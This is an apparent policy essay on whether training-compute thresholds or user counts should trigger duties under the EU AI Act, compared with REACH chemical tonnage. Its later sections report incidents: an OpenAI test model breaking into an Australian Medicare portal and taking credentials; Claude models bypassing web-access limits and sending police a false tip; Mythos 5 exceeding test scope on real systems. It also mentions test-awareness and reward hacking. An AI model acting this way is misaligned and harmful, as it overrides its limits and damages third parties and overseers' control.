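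Progress sped up at about the time developers turned to these methods. Epoch AI found that the best score on a similar index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. In a separate analysis of several measures, it found that models trained to reason at length made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Developers changed several things within a few months, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the faster progress. They also began letting models do much more computation while answering a question. This can improve the answers considerably, but it happens after training, so it does not count towards a training threshold.

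In 2026 the relationship between loss and capability changed again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Measures of capability did not accelerate as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Capability had earlier risen with little change in loss, so a regulator could not have used one fixed conversion between the two for both periods.

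The link between capability and risk is also uncertain. Anthropic ran automated tests on four recent models for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions. Lower scores are better, and they improved with the size of the pre-trained model, from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of detecting that it was being tested.

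If the pattern is real, a limit on pre-training could backfire by giving developers a reason to train smaller models with more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to raise its score by improper means. Counting reinforcement learning towards the threshold reduces that incentive, which is another argument for the broader count in Recital 111.

### How quickly the compute for a given capability falls

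Estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient vary widely. In 2025, Epoch AI gave a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) later estimated about six times a year. It puts many benchmarks on one scale so that models from different years can be compared. The table applies these rates to a capability that takes 10^26 operations to achieve today.

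| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |

At the slowest rate, a legislature could set a threshold and revisit it after an election. At the faster rates, a model as capable as today's best could fall below even the EU's threshold before a new law takes full effect.

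Kaplan's claim that algorithms have contributed more than compute supports the faster rates of efficiency gain. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, algorithms account for about 56% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grows only 1.8 times, they account for 30%. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* gives a rough guess of 60% or 80% for the true share. However, a particular company's compute may have grown less than fourfold a year, in which case algorithms could have contributed more than compute with smaller efficiency gains.

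### Forecasts of how many models will cross a fixed threshold

In 2025, forecasters were mainly concerned that fixed thresholds would soon cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI considered a threshold of 10^26 operations, and believed that xAI's Grok-3 had become the first model to exceed it in February 2025. Its central forecast was about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The forecast extrapolated trends in investment, chip performance and the length of training runs, and counted only notable models, such as those that set records or had many users.

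The forecast also estimates how many models each of Ball's two options would cover. If the threshold stayed at 10^26, 235 notable models would have exceeded it by 2030. If regulators instead raised it each year to a tenth of the largest training run, about 11 new models a year would exceed it by then.

Kaplan's disclosure suggests that Epoch AI's central forecast for the start of 2027 was too high. Epoch AI expected frontier developers to keep increasing the size of their training runs, but Anthropic, one of the leading developers, released mostly models below 10^26 in 2026. McCandlish also said that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, and such forecasts rely partly on outside estimates. But one company's figures are not enough to determine the industry total, and Epoch AI's range for 2027 was wide, from about 10 models to 80.

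If fewer models crossed the compute threshold than projected, the reason would matter more than the size of the shortfall. Epoch AI's low scenario assumed that AI progress would disappoint and investors would hold back. It did not model better algorithms separately, because there was little evidence of how they affect investment. In 2026, most of the models Anthropic released stayed below 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. A regulator who saw few models above the threshold could therefore mistake that for slow progress.

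### What compute leaves out

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That figure doesn't depend on how many people use the model, or on whether they use it to write birthday messages or to decide who gets a loan. It would also be the same whether a few researchers kept the model on a secure server or anyone could download it.

Running a model takes more operations as more people use it. If 100 million people each received 1,000 tokens a day from a model of this size, after about 15 months answering them would have taken more operations than training the model. A training threshold counts none of these operations, and even their total would not show whether many people used the model a little or a few companies used it heavily. Heim and Koessler suggest that, to cover the most widely used models, regulators could combine training compute with the number of users.

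## Whether compute is to a model what tonnage is to a substance

A supporter of compute thresholds could cite REACH as a precedent, because the EU has long used one crude number to decide how much safety evidence a company owes. As an argument from analogy, this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. REACH increases the evidence a company must provide as a countable quantity, its tonnage, goes up.
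2. This is reasonable because tonnage tracks both risk and the company's ability to pay.
3. Training compute is a countable quantity that tracks risk and ability to pay for AI models.
4. Lawmakers may therefore increase the evidence an AI developer must provide as training compute goes up.

### What REACH does with its number

The first premise is true of REACH, but AI laws so far follow the pattern only in part. REACH has four steps, each requiring more evidence, whereas the AI Act has roughly two. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, training compute helps to identify which models count as general-purpose, and the stricter tier starts at 10^25 operations. A model trained with 10^27 operations has the same list of duties as one trained with 2 × 10^25. A legislature that wanted to copy REACH would add further steps above the first threshold.

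The second premise is harder to defend, since production volume explained at most half of the variation in how much of each chemical Americans took in. Tonnage is still a sensible trigger because most of the tests it requires under REACH concern a substance's "intrinsic properties" (EUR-Lex, 2007), so a company that may be exposing many people to a substance must find out whether the exposure hurts them.

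The value of a test depends on how many people its result could protect. The Commission estimated in 2001 that the last set of tests costs €325,000. That is €325 per person if 1,000 people are exposed to the substance, and about three cents per person if ten million are. REACH thus uses a rough measure of exposure to set how much a company should spend on studying hazards.

### Two halves of risk

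The main objection to the analogy concerns the third premise. Tonnage is evidence about exposure, while training compute is mainly evidence about hazard. A company that makes a hundred tonnes of a mild soap ingredient falls in the same tonnage band as one that makes a hundred tonnes of a potent carcinogen. Likewise, a model's training compute is the same whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. If risk is roughly hazard times exposure, each measure gives almost no information about one of the two factors.

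The objection shows that compute does not do for models what tonnage does for substances. REACH is still a precedent for using a number that reflects only one of the two factors in risk, and risk rises with either factor unless the other falls to compensate. But the reason tonnage is a good trigger doesn't apply to compute. An AI rule based on that reason would use the number of users to decide how thoroughly a developer must test what its model can do. A compute threshold instead uses a rough sign of capability to decide when capability must be measured better, much as a doctor orders a scan after an abnormal blood test. That can be a good reason for a threshold, but REACH is not a precedent for it.

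The other part of the third premise, ability to pay, applies better to compute. Tonnage reflects sales, so a company in the top band usually has income from the substance. But compute reflects money already spent, and a start-up that has used most of its funding on one large training run may have no customers when its duties begin. The investors who paid for the run could presumably pay for the tests as well.

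### Whether capable models have more users

Defenders of compute can reply that it is also a sign of exposure, because people are likely to use more capable models more widely and rely on them more. Heim and Koessler make this argument and give the example of biased answers, which affect more people, and more seriously, when a model is widely used. They offer no data on usage, so their claim is more a plausible expectation than a finding.

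Cheap models are a hard test for the analogy between compute and tonnage. The computation needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so a model with 20 billion parameters needs about a twentieth as much per token as Llama 3.1 405B. A company that offers a free service to millions of people therefore has a strong reason to give them the small model and charge for the large one. OpenAI did this in 2023, when free users of ChatGPT got GPT-3.5 and paying subscribers could use the more capable GPT-4. Free users far outnumbered subscribers. Heim and Koessler list GPT-4 among the models probably above 10^25 operations, while outside estimates put GPT-3.5 below that.

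Some models also have a lot of compute but few users. According to Heim and Koessler, by July 2024 Inflection-2 was the only model available in the EU with an official compute figure above 10^25 operations. It came from a start-up whose chatbot had far fewer users than ChatGPT.

These cases don't refute the general tendency. A model that can do more has more possible uses, and a company that can afford a huge training run can usually afford to advertise. But tests of this tendency that use data from several years need care, because training compute and AI use have both grown quickly. The two would rise together even if the most popular models in any given year were trained with relatively little compute.

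The claim about reliance is more convincing than the claim about the number of users. People have good reason to give harder and more important tasks to a more capable model. Compute may therefore be some evidence of how much each user depends on a model, but little evidence of how many users it has.

### Changes after launch

A company's tonnage can rise or fall every year, and its duties change with it. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1435* (2020), a company that reaches a higher band has three months to update its registration. If it first needs new results from the basic tests, it must start negotiating with a laboratory within three months, and the deadline for the update runs from when the final test reports arrive. The Commission set no deadline for recording a move to a lower band. It reasoned that the drop might be temporary and that a late update would not endanger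 anyone.

Training compute can grow a little if the developer trains the model further, but it cannot fall. A model that has lost nearly all its users still has the compute that put it in the stricter tier.

A company's tonnage of a chemical can rise or fall past a fixed threshold, but a model's training compute stays the same. The AI Act makes up for this in two ways. A developer can argue to the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk despite being above the threshold. The Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, so a model could leave the tier because the threshold rose. Neither route depends on the model losing users.

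### What a regulator can know before release

Compute has a clear advantage in timing, which the Commission's guidelines rely on. They note that training a large model "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", as quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criteria for systemic risk or learning that its model will meet them.

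Heim and Koessler rule out user numbers as a first filter because users can't be counted before a model is released, though they accept that developers sometimes know the numbers in advance. A company that plans to build a new model into a product with 100 million existing customers would know, for example. For a new service, the developer has only a forecast. The AI Act allows for forecasts, since the European Commission's *Recital 111* page includes the number of users a model "may affect" among the things a threshold could take into account.

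REACH shows that a volume trigger can apply early enough. Under its "No data, no market" rule, a company has to register a substance before it goes above one tonne a year. An AI law could likewise forbid a developer to go above a certain number of users until it had submitted its evidence. This would work for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can stop accepting new accounts, but not for a model that anyone can download.

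A trigger based on user numbers cannot address harm that occurs before a model has any users. For example, someone could steal a model during training. The AI Act's duty to assess systemic risks covers those from a model's development as well as its release and use, according to SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024). Heim and Koessler make the broader point that a measure available only after an irreversible harm cannot prevent it, so a law also needs a measure available in advance. For harms of this kind, the case for compute depends on when it can be measured and does not need the comparison with chemicals.

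### Making another tonne and making another copy

A company has to make a second tonne of solvent to supply a second customer with one. It needs raw materials and room in its plant, which limits how fast exposure can grow, and the extra tonne generates invoices and shipping records. A developer only has to copy a file to supply another customer with a model. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The copy costs almost nothing compared with the training run, and whoever receives it can make more.

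Limiting the number of copies of a model therefore gives little protection. REACH exempts some research from registration partly because the company controls a limited amount of the substance, and ECHA can require it to collect what is left over. But a thief who takes one copy of a model, unlike one who takes a drum of a chemical, can supply the world with it, given enough computers to run it. The developer cannot get the copies back.

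The number of copies of a model is a poor measure of exposure to it. A developer can serve millions of people from a few hundred copies of one model in its data centres, while hobbyists may download a hundred thousand copies of another and never open most of them. A law that counted copies as REACH counts tonnes would rank the second model far above the first.

### Computation spent on answering users

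Copying a model takes few resources, but running it takes substantial computation. Each answer requires more computation, just as each tonne of a substance requires more raw material, so the computation used to serve users is the nearest AI counterpart of tonnage. It starts at zero, grows with demand, and can be totalled for each calendar year.

Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so

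serving compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens served.

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and generating each token takes 8.1 × 10^11. Answering users has therefore taken as much computation as training once they have received about 47 trillion tokens.

A simpler calculation gives the same figure. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token and serving takes about two, so serving has used as much compute as training once the model has served three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For a model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, that is 46.8 trillion. The number of parameters cancels out, so the figure would be the same for a model a twentieth of the size trained on the same amount of text.

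That cancellation shows a flaw in using operations as the unit. Once each model has served 47 trillion tokens, people have received the same amount of text from both, but the smaller model has used a twentieth of the computation. A threshold in operations would again miss small models with many users. Counting tokens avoids this problem, and a token served is probably the closest AI equivalent to a tonne sold.

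One weakness of counting tokens is that the total can soar without more people being affected, for example when a developer sets a model to reason at length before it answers or one customer runs software agents all night. Extra computation while serving a model can also make it more capable. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in a single pass, but might take only 10^24 if it can make repeated attempts or reason for longer. A rise in serving compute can therefore mean more exposure, more hazard or both, whereas selling another tonne of a chemical does not make it more toxic.

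Ansari compares the AI Act, the since-revoked US executive order of 2023 and the emerging British code of practice, and finds that none attaches a duty to computation after training. This computation would also be harder to measure than training. A training run is one long job for one large customer, while a popular service handles many small requests, often generated by software. Monitoring individual requests would intrude on users' privacy, though a regulator that wanted only a yearly total would not need to read them. The total would not include models that run on people's own computers.

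### A substance and a model over five years

Suppose a chemical company's output of a new substance grows from 0.9 tonnes a year to 1,200 over five years. In the same period, a developer trains a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, releases it in the second year and reaches 50 million monthly users in the fifth.

The volume rule for the substance is REACH. A hypothetical volume rule for the model, with the same proportions, would have steps at 45,000, 450,000, 4.5 million and 45 million monthly users. The top step is the figure in the Digital Services Act, and the others are invented. The input rule for the model is the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations.

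| Year | Tonnes made | Model's users | What starts under the volume rules | What starts for the model under the input rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | None, in training | Nothing | Notice to the European Commission |
| 2 | 8 | 300,000 | First set of evidence | By release: testing, risk assessment, security and incident reporting |
| 3 | 60 | 3 million | Second set and a safety report | Nothing new |
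| 4 | 400 | 20 million | Proposals for long-term studies | Nothing new |
| 5 | 1,200 | 50 million | Proposals for the last set of studies | Nothing new |

The volume rule requires little of the chemical company while few people can come into contact with the substance, but output grows before the test evidence arrives. If output is even within each year, the company reaches 100 tonnes at the end of March in year 4. It then has up to six months to propose the long-term tests, and ECHA has another 180 days to draft a decision. If both take the full time, the draft is finished in late March of year 5. By then the company has made about 770 tonnes in all, and none of the tests has begun. The company reaches the top band seven months later.

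An input rule for the substance would have to count something like the cost of developing it. The company would owe every test in year 1, when the volume was only 0.9 tonnes, if development had cost more than the limit. If it had cost less, the company would owe no tests even in year 5, when the volume was 1,200 tonnes.

The input rule requires the developer to notify the Commission while the model is still in training, when the user rule would require nothing even if the developer left the model open to theft. After release, the input rule's list of duties is the same at 300,000 users as at 50 million. The work those duties involve may grow, because the developer has to assess risks from the model's use, and a conscientious developer would revisit its assessment as the audience grew. But no numerical threshold in the rule requires it to. If each of the 50 million users receives 1,000 tokens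 a day, the model serves about 18 trillion tokens in a year. That takes 1.5 × 10^25 operations, one and a half times the AI Act's threshold for training, but this computation triggers no duties.

Suppose the developer had instead trained a model with 20 billion parameters on the same text, using 1.9 × 10^24 operations, and it had attracted the same 50 million people. The user rule would impose all four sets of duties by year 5, while the compute threshold would never impose any. The model would enter the stricter tier only if the Commission chose to put it there on other grounds.

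## Which AI harms grow with the number of users

Whether the law should cover a small model with 50 million users depends on how the model could cause harm. Some harms affect a small share of ordinary users, so the total harm grows with the number of users. Others require only one malicious user who gets enough help from the model. A developer can also cause harm while testing a model or using it inside the company, even if the model has no customers.

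### Harms that add up

When ordinary use harms a small share of people, the expected total is

harm = users × rate of harm per user.

Doubling the number of users doubles the harm, provided the new users resemble the old ones. Tonnage is a reasonable trigger for legal duties on chemicals because harm grows with quantity in the same way.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains figures that could go into this formula. The company estimated that, in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time (Dataconomy, 2025), so these percentages correspond to at least 1.2 million people a week in each of the first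 two groups and 560,000 in the third, with some people in more than one group.

These are estimates of how many people show signs of distress, not of how many ChatGPT harmed. OpenAI points out that emotional distress exists in every society, so a service with this many users will inevitably encounter it. Estimating the harm would also require knowing how often the model replied badly and how much worse off people were as a result. OpenAI reports that in more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. It does not estimate what happened to people after their conversations. Some may have benefited from talking to ChatGPT, and benefits also grow with the number of users.

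Rare events are also hard to count. Suppose one user in 1,000 is at risk, and a detection system finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of everyone else. The system would report a rate of 0.15% instead of 0.1%, and a third of the people it flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. In a later post, it acknowledged that warning signs can be subtle or spread across messages, so it probably misses some people too. Even the clinicians who rated the model's replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

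The rate of harm per user can change while the number of users stays the same. OpenAI estimates that its update reduced unsatisfactory replies in real conversations about self-harm by 65%. All else being equal, the number of users would have to almost triple to cancel out that improvement. A regulator can therefore use user numbers to find where a small improvement would help the most people, but not to find which model is worst.

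User numbers also determine whether a developer can measure the rate of harm. Suppose a model seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year. A year-long trial with 1,000 people would have about a 1% chance of including a case, and the developer would need about 300,000 people for a 95% chance. With 45 million users, it could expect 450 cases a year, enough to study. A developer that has just finished training a model has no users to study, however much compute the training took. This is a good reason to make some duties depend on user numbers.

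### Small biases across millions of people

Harms to what people know and believe can add up in the same way. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines risks that exist only when many people use a particular model. A chatbot influences what information its users see and how they see it. The effect on one person may be slight and gradual, but a popular model has that effect on millions.

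Harms that grow with the number of users can come from a model that tends to argue against regulating AI, reinforces gender stereotypes in the stories it writes, or misleads people about climate change. A bias towards American norms could also make societies more alike and serve some groups of users less well. These harms do not require an advanced model or a user with bad intentions.

A model's political slant can shift public opinion more when everyone uses the same model. As a hypothetical example, suppose the slant changes the opinion of one user in 1,000. If 100 million people use the model, 100,000 of them move in the same direction. If those people are instead split equally among ten models, each as likely to slant one way as the other, each model changes the opinions of 10,000 people. Shifts in opposite directions then partly cancel, and the typical net shift is about √10 × 10,000,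 or 32,000 people.

This supports counting the users of each model separately, as the experts propose. However, the ten developers might train on similar text and produce models with similar slants. The total would then be 100,000 again, even though every model would be well below a threshold of 45 million users. REACH has the same weakness when ten companies each import a little of the same substance.

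Röttger and colleagues explain how the harm could arise, but they do not estimate how many people have changed their minds because of a biased model, so a regulator cannot take a rate for the formula from their work.

They also ask whether the AI Act's stricter tier would reduce these harms. They examined the third draft of the Code of Practice, which describes how developers can meet their duties under the Act. The draft's four main risks all came from advanced capabilities, and some duties, such as protecting a model against theft, have little to do with bias. Most of the other duties were general enough to help. For example, a developer has to report on its model's risks and precautions, and could include tests for bias. A trigger based on user numbers could therefore work with the existing duties, but a company that entered the tier because of its popularity would also have to do some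 work unrelated to that popularity.

### Harms that need one misuser

A criminal who gets useful help from a model in attacking a hospital's computers can hurt thousands of people who have never used the model. In such cases, the number of users measures how many people might cause the harm, rather than how many might suffer it. If each of N users independently has a probability p of causing it, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N. Therefore,

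chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The table shows the result for three invented values of p.

| Users | p = 1 in 100 million | p = 1 in 1 million | p = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 million | 1% | 63% | Near certainty |
| 45 million | 36% | Near certainty | Near certainty |

If one user in a million is a misuser, growth from 10,000 users to one million raises the chance of having at least one misuser from 1% to 63%. By 45 million users, that chance is so close to 100% that further growth barely changes it. The expected number of misusers keeps rising, from one at a million users to 45 at 45 million. If each commits a separate fraud, the total harm rises with their number. The levelling off in the chance matters when the first incident does most of the damage, as it would if one person started an epidemic.

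p depends partly on what the model can do, because it is roughly the share of users who would attempt the harm multiplied by the chance that the model's help makes an attempt succeed. If one user in 10,000 would try and one attempt in 100 would succeed, p is one in a million. If the model is too weak to help, p is zero, and the number of users makes no difference. If a more capable model raises the success rate to one in ten, the chance of at least one incident among 10,000 users rises from 1% to about 10%, the same as if the weaker model had ten times as many users. Training compute is some evidence of p, so a regulator needs both compute and the user count, N, to estimate the chance of at least one incident.

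The formula probably overstates how much the number of users matters, because it assumes that misusers are spread evenly among models. A determined criminal will look for the most useful model available, and can sign up for a public service with 10,000 users as easily as one with 45 million. A regulator that waits until a model is popular may therefore act too late. The formula better describes opportunists, who misuse whichever model they already have. In either case, the developer can reduce p by checking who its customers are and blocking dangerous requests.

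### Harms without any customers

If a model has no users, both formulas give a risk of zero. This is wrong for models that can act on their own, for example by browsing the web and running software. For these, it makes more sense to count runs, the separate occasions on which someone sets the model to work:

expected incidents = runs × chance of an incident per run.

OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The most serious case involved a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked a test model about spending on skin medicines. When the model could not find the answer, it broke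 into the portal and took internal files and login credentials. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that, according to the Australian government, some of the files were not public. OpenAI said its models took no records about individual patients from any of the four agencies affected.

OpenAI used the test model internally, without the safety measures in its public products. The model was not on the market, so it had no customers to count toward a legal threshold. OpenAI noticed the activity only in mid-August, when it reviewed old training runs, and told the agency responsible for the portal on 10 September.

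A user trigger could have covered this model if it applied to the whole company, because OpenAI's other models had hundreds of millions of users. But a start-up that trained the same model before selling anything would have had no duties. A compute trigger could apply to both companies if the model was above the threshold and the law covered models that were not yet on sale.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several incidents in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data and got around limits on its own web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*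 (2026) reports that the incidents prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The test took place on 18 July, and Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Unlike OpenAI's test model, Haiku 4.5 was on sale to businesses and developers, but these customers played no part in the incident, which could have happened just as easily before the model went on sale. Anthropic has since stopped using live web access in its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site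 Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than some earlier ones. The company disclosed in July that Mythos 5, an internal research model and others had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that after finding a fourth incident, the company searched about 481 million transcripts, or records of its models' work, and found no other case as severe. The four incidents amount to about one for every 120 million transcripts.

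The rate was very different when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The Institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. The two figures are not directly comparable, because most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do similar damage. They still show that the chance of an incident depends heavily on the task, the safeguards and the model's internet access, and the number of customers does not directly affect any of these.

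Someone who steals an unreleased model to misuse it has a p far above one in a million, and the developer can no longer block their dangerous requests. Such a theft could therefore be a serious risk even though N is one.

### Whether reach can cause a catastrophe

Röttger and colleagues think risks from reach are probably less severe than risks from advanced capabilities, because "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes". But they think harms from reach are "almost certainly materialising right now", while they see no consensus on how likely the dangers from advanced capabilities are or how bad they would be.

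The study's claim about catastrophes is probably right for the biases it discusses. People's beliefs change gradually, which gives researchers time to notice the problem and developers time to correct it. But the study leaves out models in critical settings such as infrastructure, healthcare and finance. If thousands of hospitals used one model to check drug doses, a faulty update could endanger patients in all of them on the same day. The danger would come from how heavily the hospitals relied on the model, which a count of their staff would measure poorly.

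Harms that add up across users can also be as large in total as the expected harm from a catastrophe. A disaster that would kill a million people and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. A chatbot with 500 million users would have the same expected toll if it caused one extra death a year for every 500,000 users. A regulator might still put more effort into preventing the disaster, since a society may struggle to recover from losing so many people at once, but that doesn't justify ignoring the chatbot.

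The claim that harms are already occurring is almost certainly true, because even a tiny rate of harm produces some cases among hundreds of millions of users. If a chatbot harmed one person in 100 million, we would expect eight cases among 800 million users, and the chance of having none would be about one in 3,000. But a regulator can learn very little from the claim, since it would be true even if the harm were trivial or the benefits were many times larger. It is a stronger argument for a duty to measure the harm than for a duty to restrict the model.

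The contrast between harms that grow with the number of users and harms from advanced capabilities has weakened since the experts wrote. Models broke into real systems in 2026, so harms from capability are also occurring now, though the known damage has been limited so far. The experts associated such harms more closely with deliberate misuse, but nobody had asked these models to attack real organisations. The main remaining difference is how bad the worst case could be, and on that the experts' view still seems right.

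### Four models under both triggers

The comparison below applies two thresholds from EU law, 10^25 operations and 45 million monthly users, to four models. It ignores where the users live, and the companion chatbot is hypothetical.

| Model | Above 10^25 operations? | Above 45 million users? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier assistant with over 100 million users | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Probably | No |
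| Companion chatbot with 5 million users | No | No |
| ESM3, a biology model | No | Almost certainly not |

Both the compute trigger and the user trigger should cover a frontier assistant. The compute trigger imposes duties early enough to deal with theft and dangerous capabilities. The number of users is a reason to study the assistant's effects on mental health and public opinion. The user trigger would also cover a smaller model offered to 80 million free users, which the compute trigger could miss.

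Claude Mythos Preview appears to be a powerful model that Anthropic gives only to selected organisations. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's documentation for the model, includes advice for "Project Glasswing users" rather than the general public. One outside guess is that Anthropic's Mythos models took more than 10^26 operations to train. Even if 100 organisations each gave 1,000 employees access, the model would have 100,000 users, far below 45 million.

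The compute trigger should cover a model like this, because a few organisations can use it very heavily. According to the digest, Anthropic's monitoring found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. If the organisations generated a million responses a day, that could mean up to 100 cases daily. However, limiting access is itself a precaution. If vetting reduces p, the chance that a given user is a serious misuser, from one in a million to one in 100 million, the chance of at least one serious misuser among 100,000 people falls from about 10% to 0.1%. In return, a law could reasonably reduce some duties concerning public use, much as REACH does for contained intermediates, while keeping those on security and testing.

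Suppose training the companion chatbot took 6 × 10^23 operations, well below the compute threshold. Its 5 million users are also only a ninth of the number needed to meet the user trigger. Yet it could do as much harm as the assistant. If 3% of its users became unhealthily attached to it, that would be 150,000 people, the same number as 0.15% of the assistant's 100 million users. A higher rate is plausible for a product that invites attachment, but OpenAI's figures cannot confirm this because they cover only ChatGPT.

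The law should therefore require this developer to provide evidence about dependence and self-harm, although neither trigger does. A threshold of one million users would cover the chatbot, but also translation apps and other services with little risk of this kind. Röttger and colleagues warn that a criterion based only on reach could burden more companies and draw attention away from advanced capabilities. A lower threshold that applies only to companion services would avoid much of this problem. It would also fit the evidence from chemicals, where the way people use a substance predicts exposure better than volume alone. The duties should match the reason for imposing them, since a regulator would learn little about lonely users by testing whether the chatbot helps with cyberattacks.

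The result could change if the company built its chatbot on someone else's model. The experts would count the users of every app that runs on the model, so the model might pass 45 million users even though the chatbot had only 5 million. The duties would then fall on the model's developer, which may have no control over how the chatbot encourages attachment.

ESM3 designs proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. This can help researchers develop medicines and vaccines, but it might also help someone develop a biological weapon. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) puts the model's training compute at about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. ESM3's specialised purpose makes it very unlikely to reach 45 million users.

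More compute would not necessarily bring ESM3 into the stricter tier, because a model must first count as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, but ESM3 generates proteins. Qureshi and colleagues think the Commission could interpret the definition more broadly and then place ESM3 in the tier by its own decision. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for such decisions, mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output.

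It is less clear whether ESM3 belongs there. Qureshi and colleagues judge that it could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but they relied on the model's documentation and did not test the model. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk. This disagreement is a good reason to require an assessment, but a weak reason to restrict the model before the assessment is done. The number of users would not help much with the decision, because the main concern is that a single capable person could misuse the model.

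Compute may be misleading here as well. ESM3 comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, while the other two are available only through an online service with safety filters. Qureshi and colleagues attribute the 10^24 operations to the smallest version, but its 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report imply only about 6.5 × 10^21. The same calculation gives 4.5 × 10^23 for the largest version, which would reach 10^24 if its developer trained it on the full data a little more than twice. The 10^24 figure therefore probably belongs to the largest version.

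If so, the version with the fewest controls is below even the 10^23 FLOP in the Commission's guidelines. Lowering the compute threshold would cover the filtered version first, and a threshold low enough to cover the downloadable one would also cover many harmless models. A trigger for biological models should instead depend on the kind of training data or on what the finished model can do.

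## User numbers in the EU AI Act and how to count them

The AI Act already lets the European Commission consider how many people use a model when deciding whether the model belongs in the stricter tier. No number of users puts a model there automatically, so the Commission must decide on each model separately. The Act does not make clear whether wide use alone would be a lawful reason. The Commission would also need a reliable count of users, which only the companies that offer a model can currently produce.

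### Two routes into the stricter tier

Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model can become a systemic-risk model in two ways.

Point (a) covers models with what the Act calls high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Benchmarks and other technical tools can show that a model has them, and a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to. The developer can object, but the stricter duties apply as soon as the model crosses the threshold and end only if the European Commission accepts the developer's arguments.

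Point (b) covers models that the Commission designates because they have "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those in point (a). The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. According to the Commission, a developer whose model is below 10^25 operations does not have to notify anyone or meet the stricter duties unless the model is designated.

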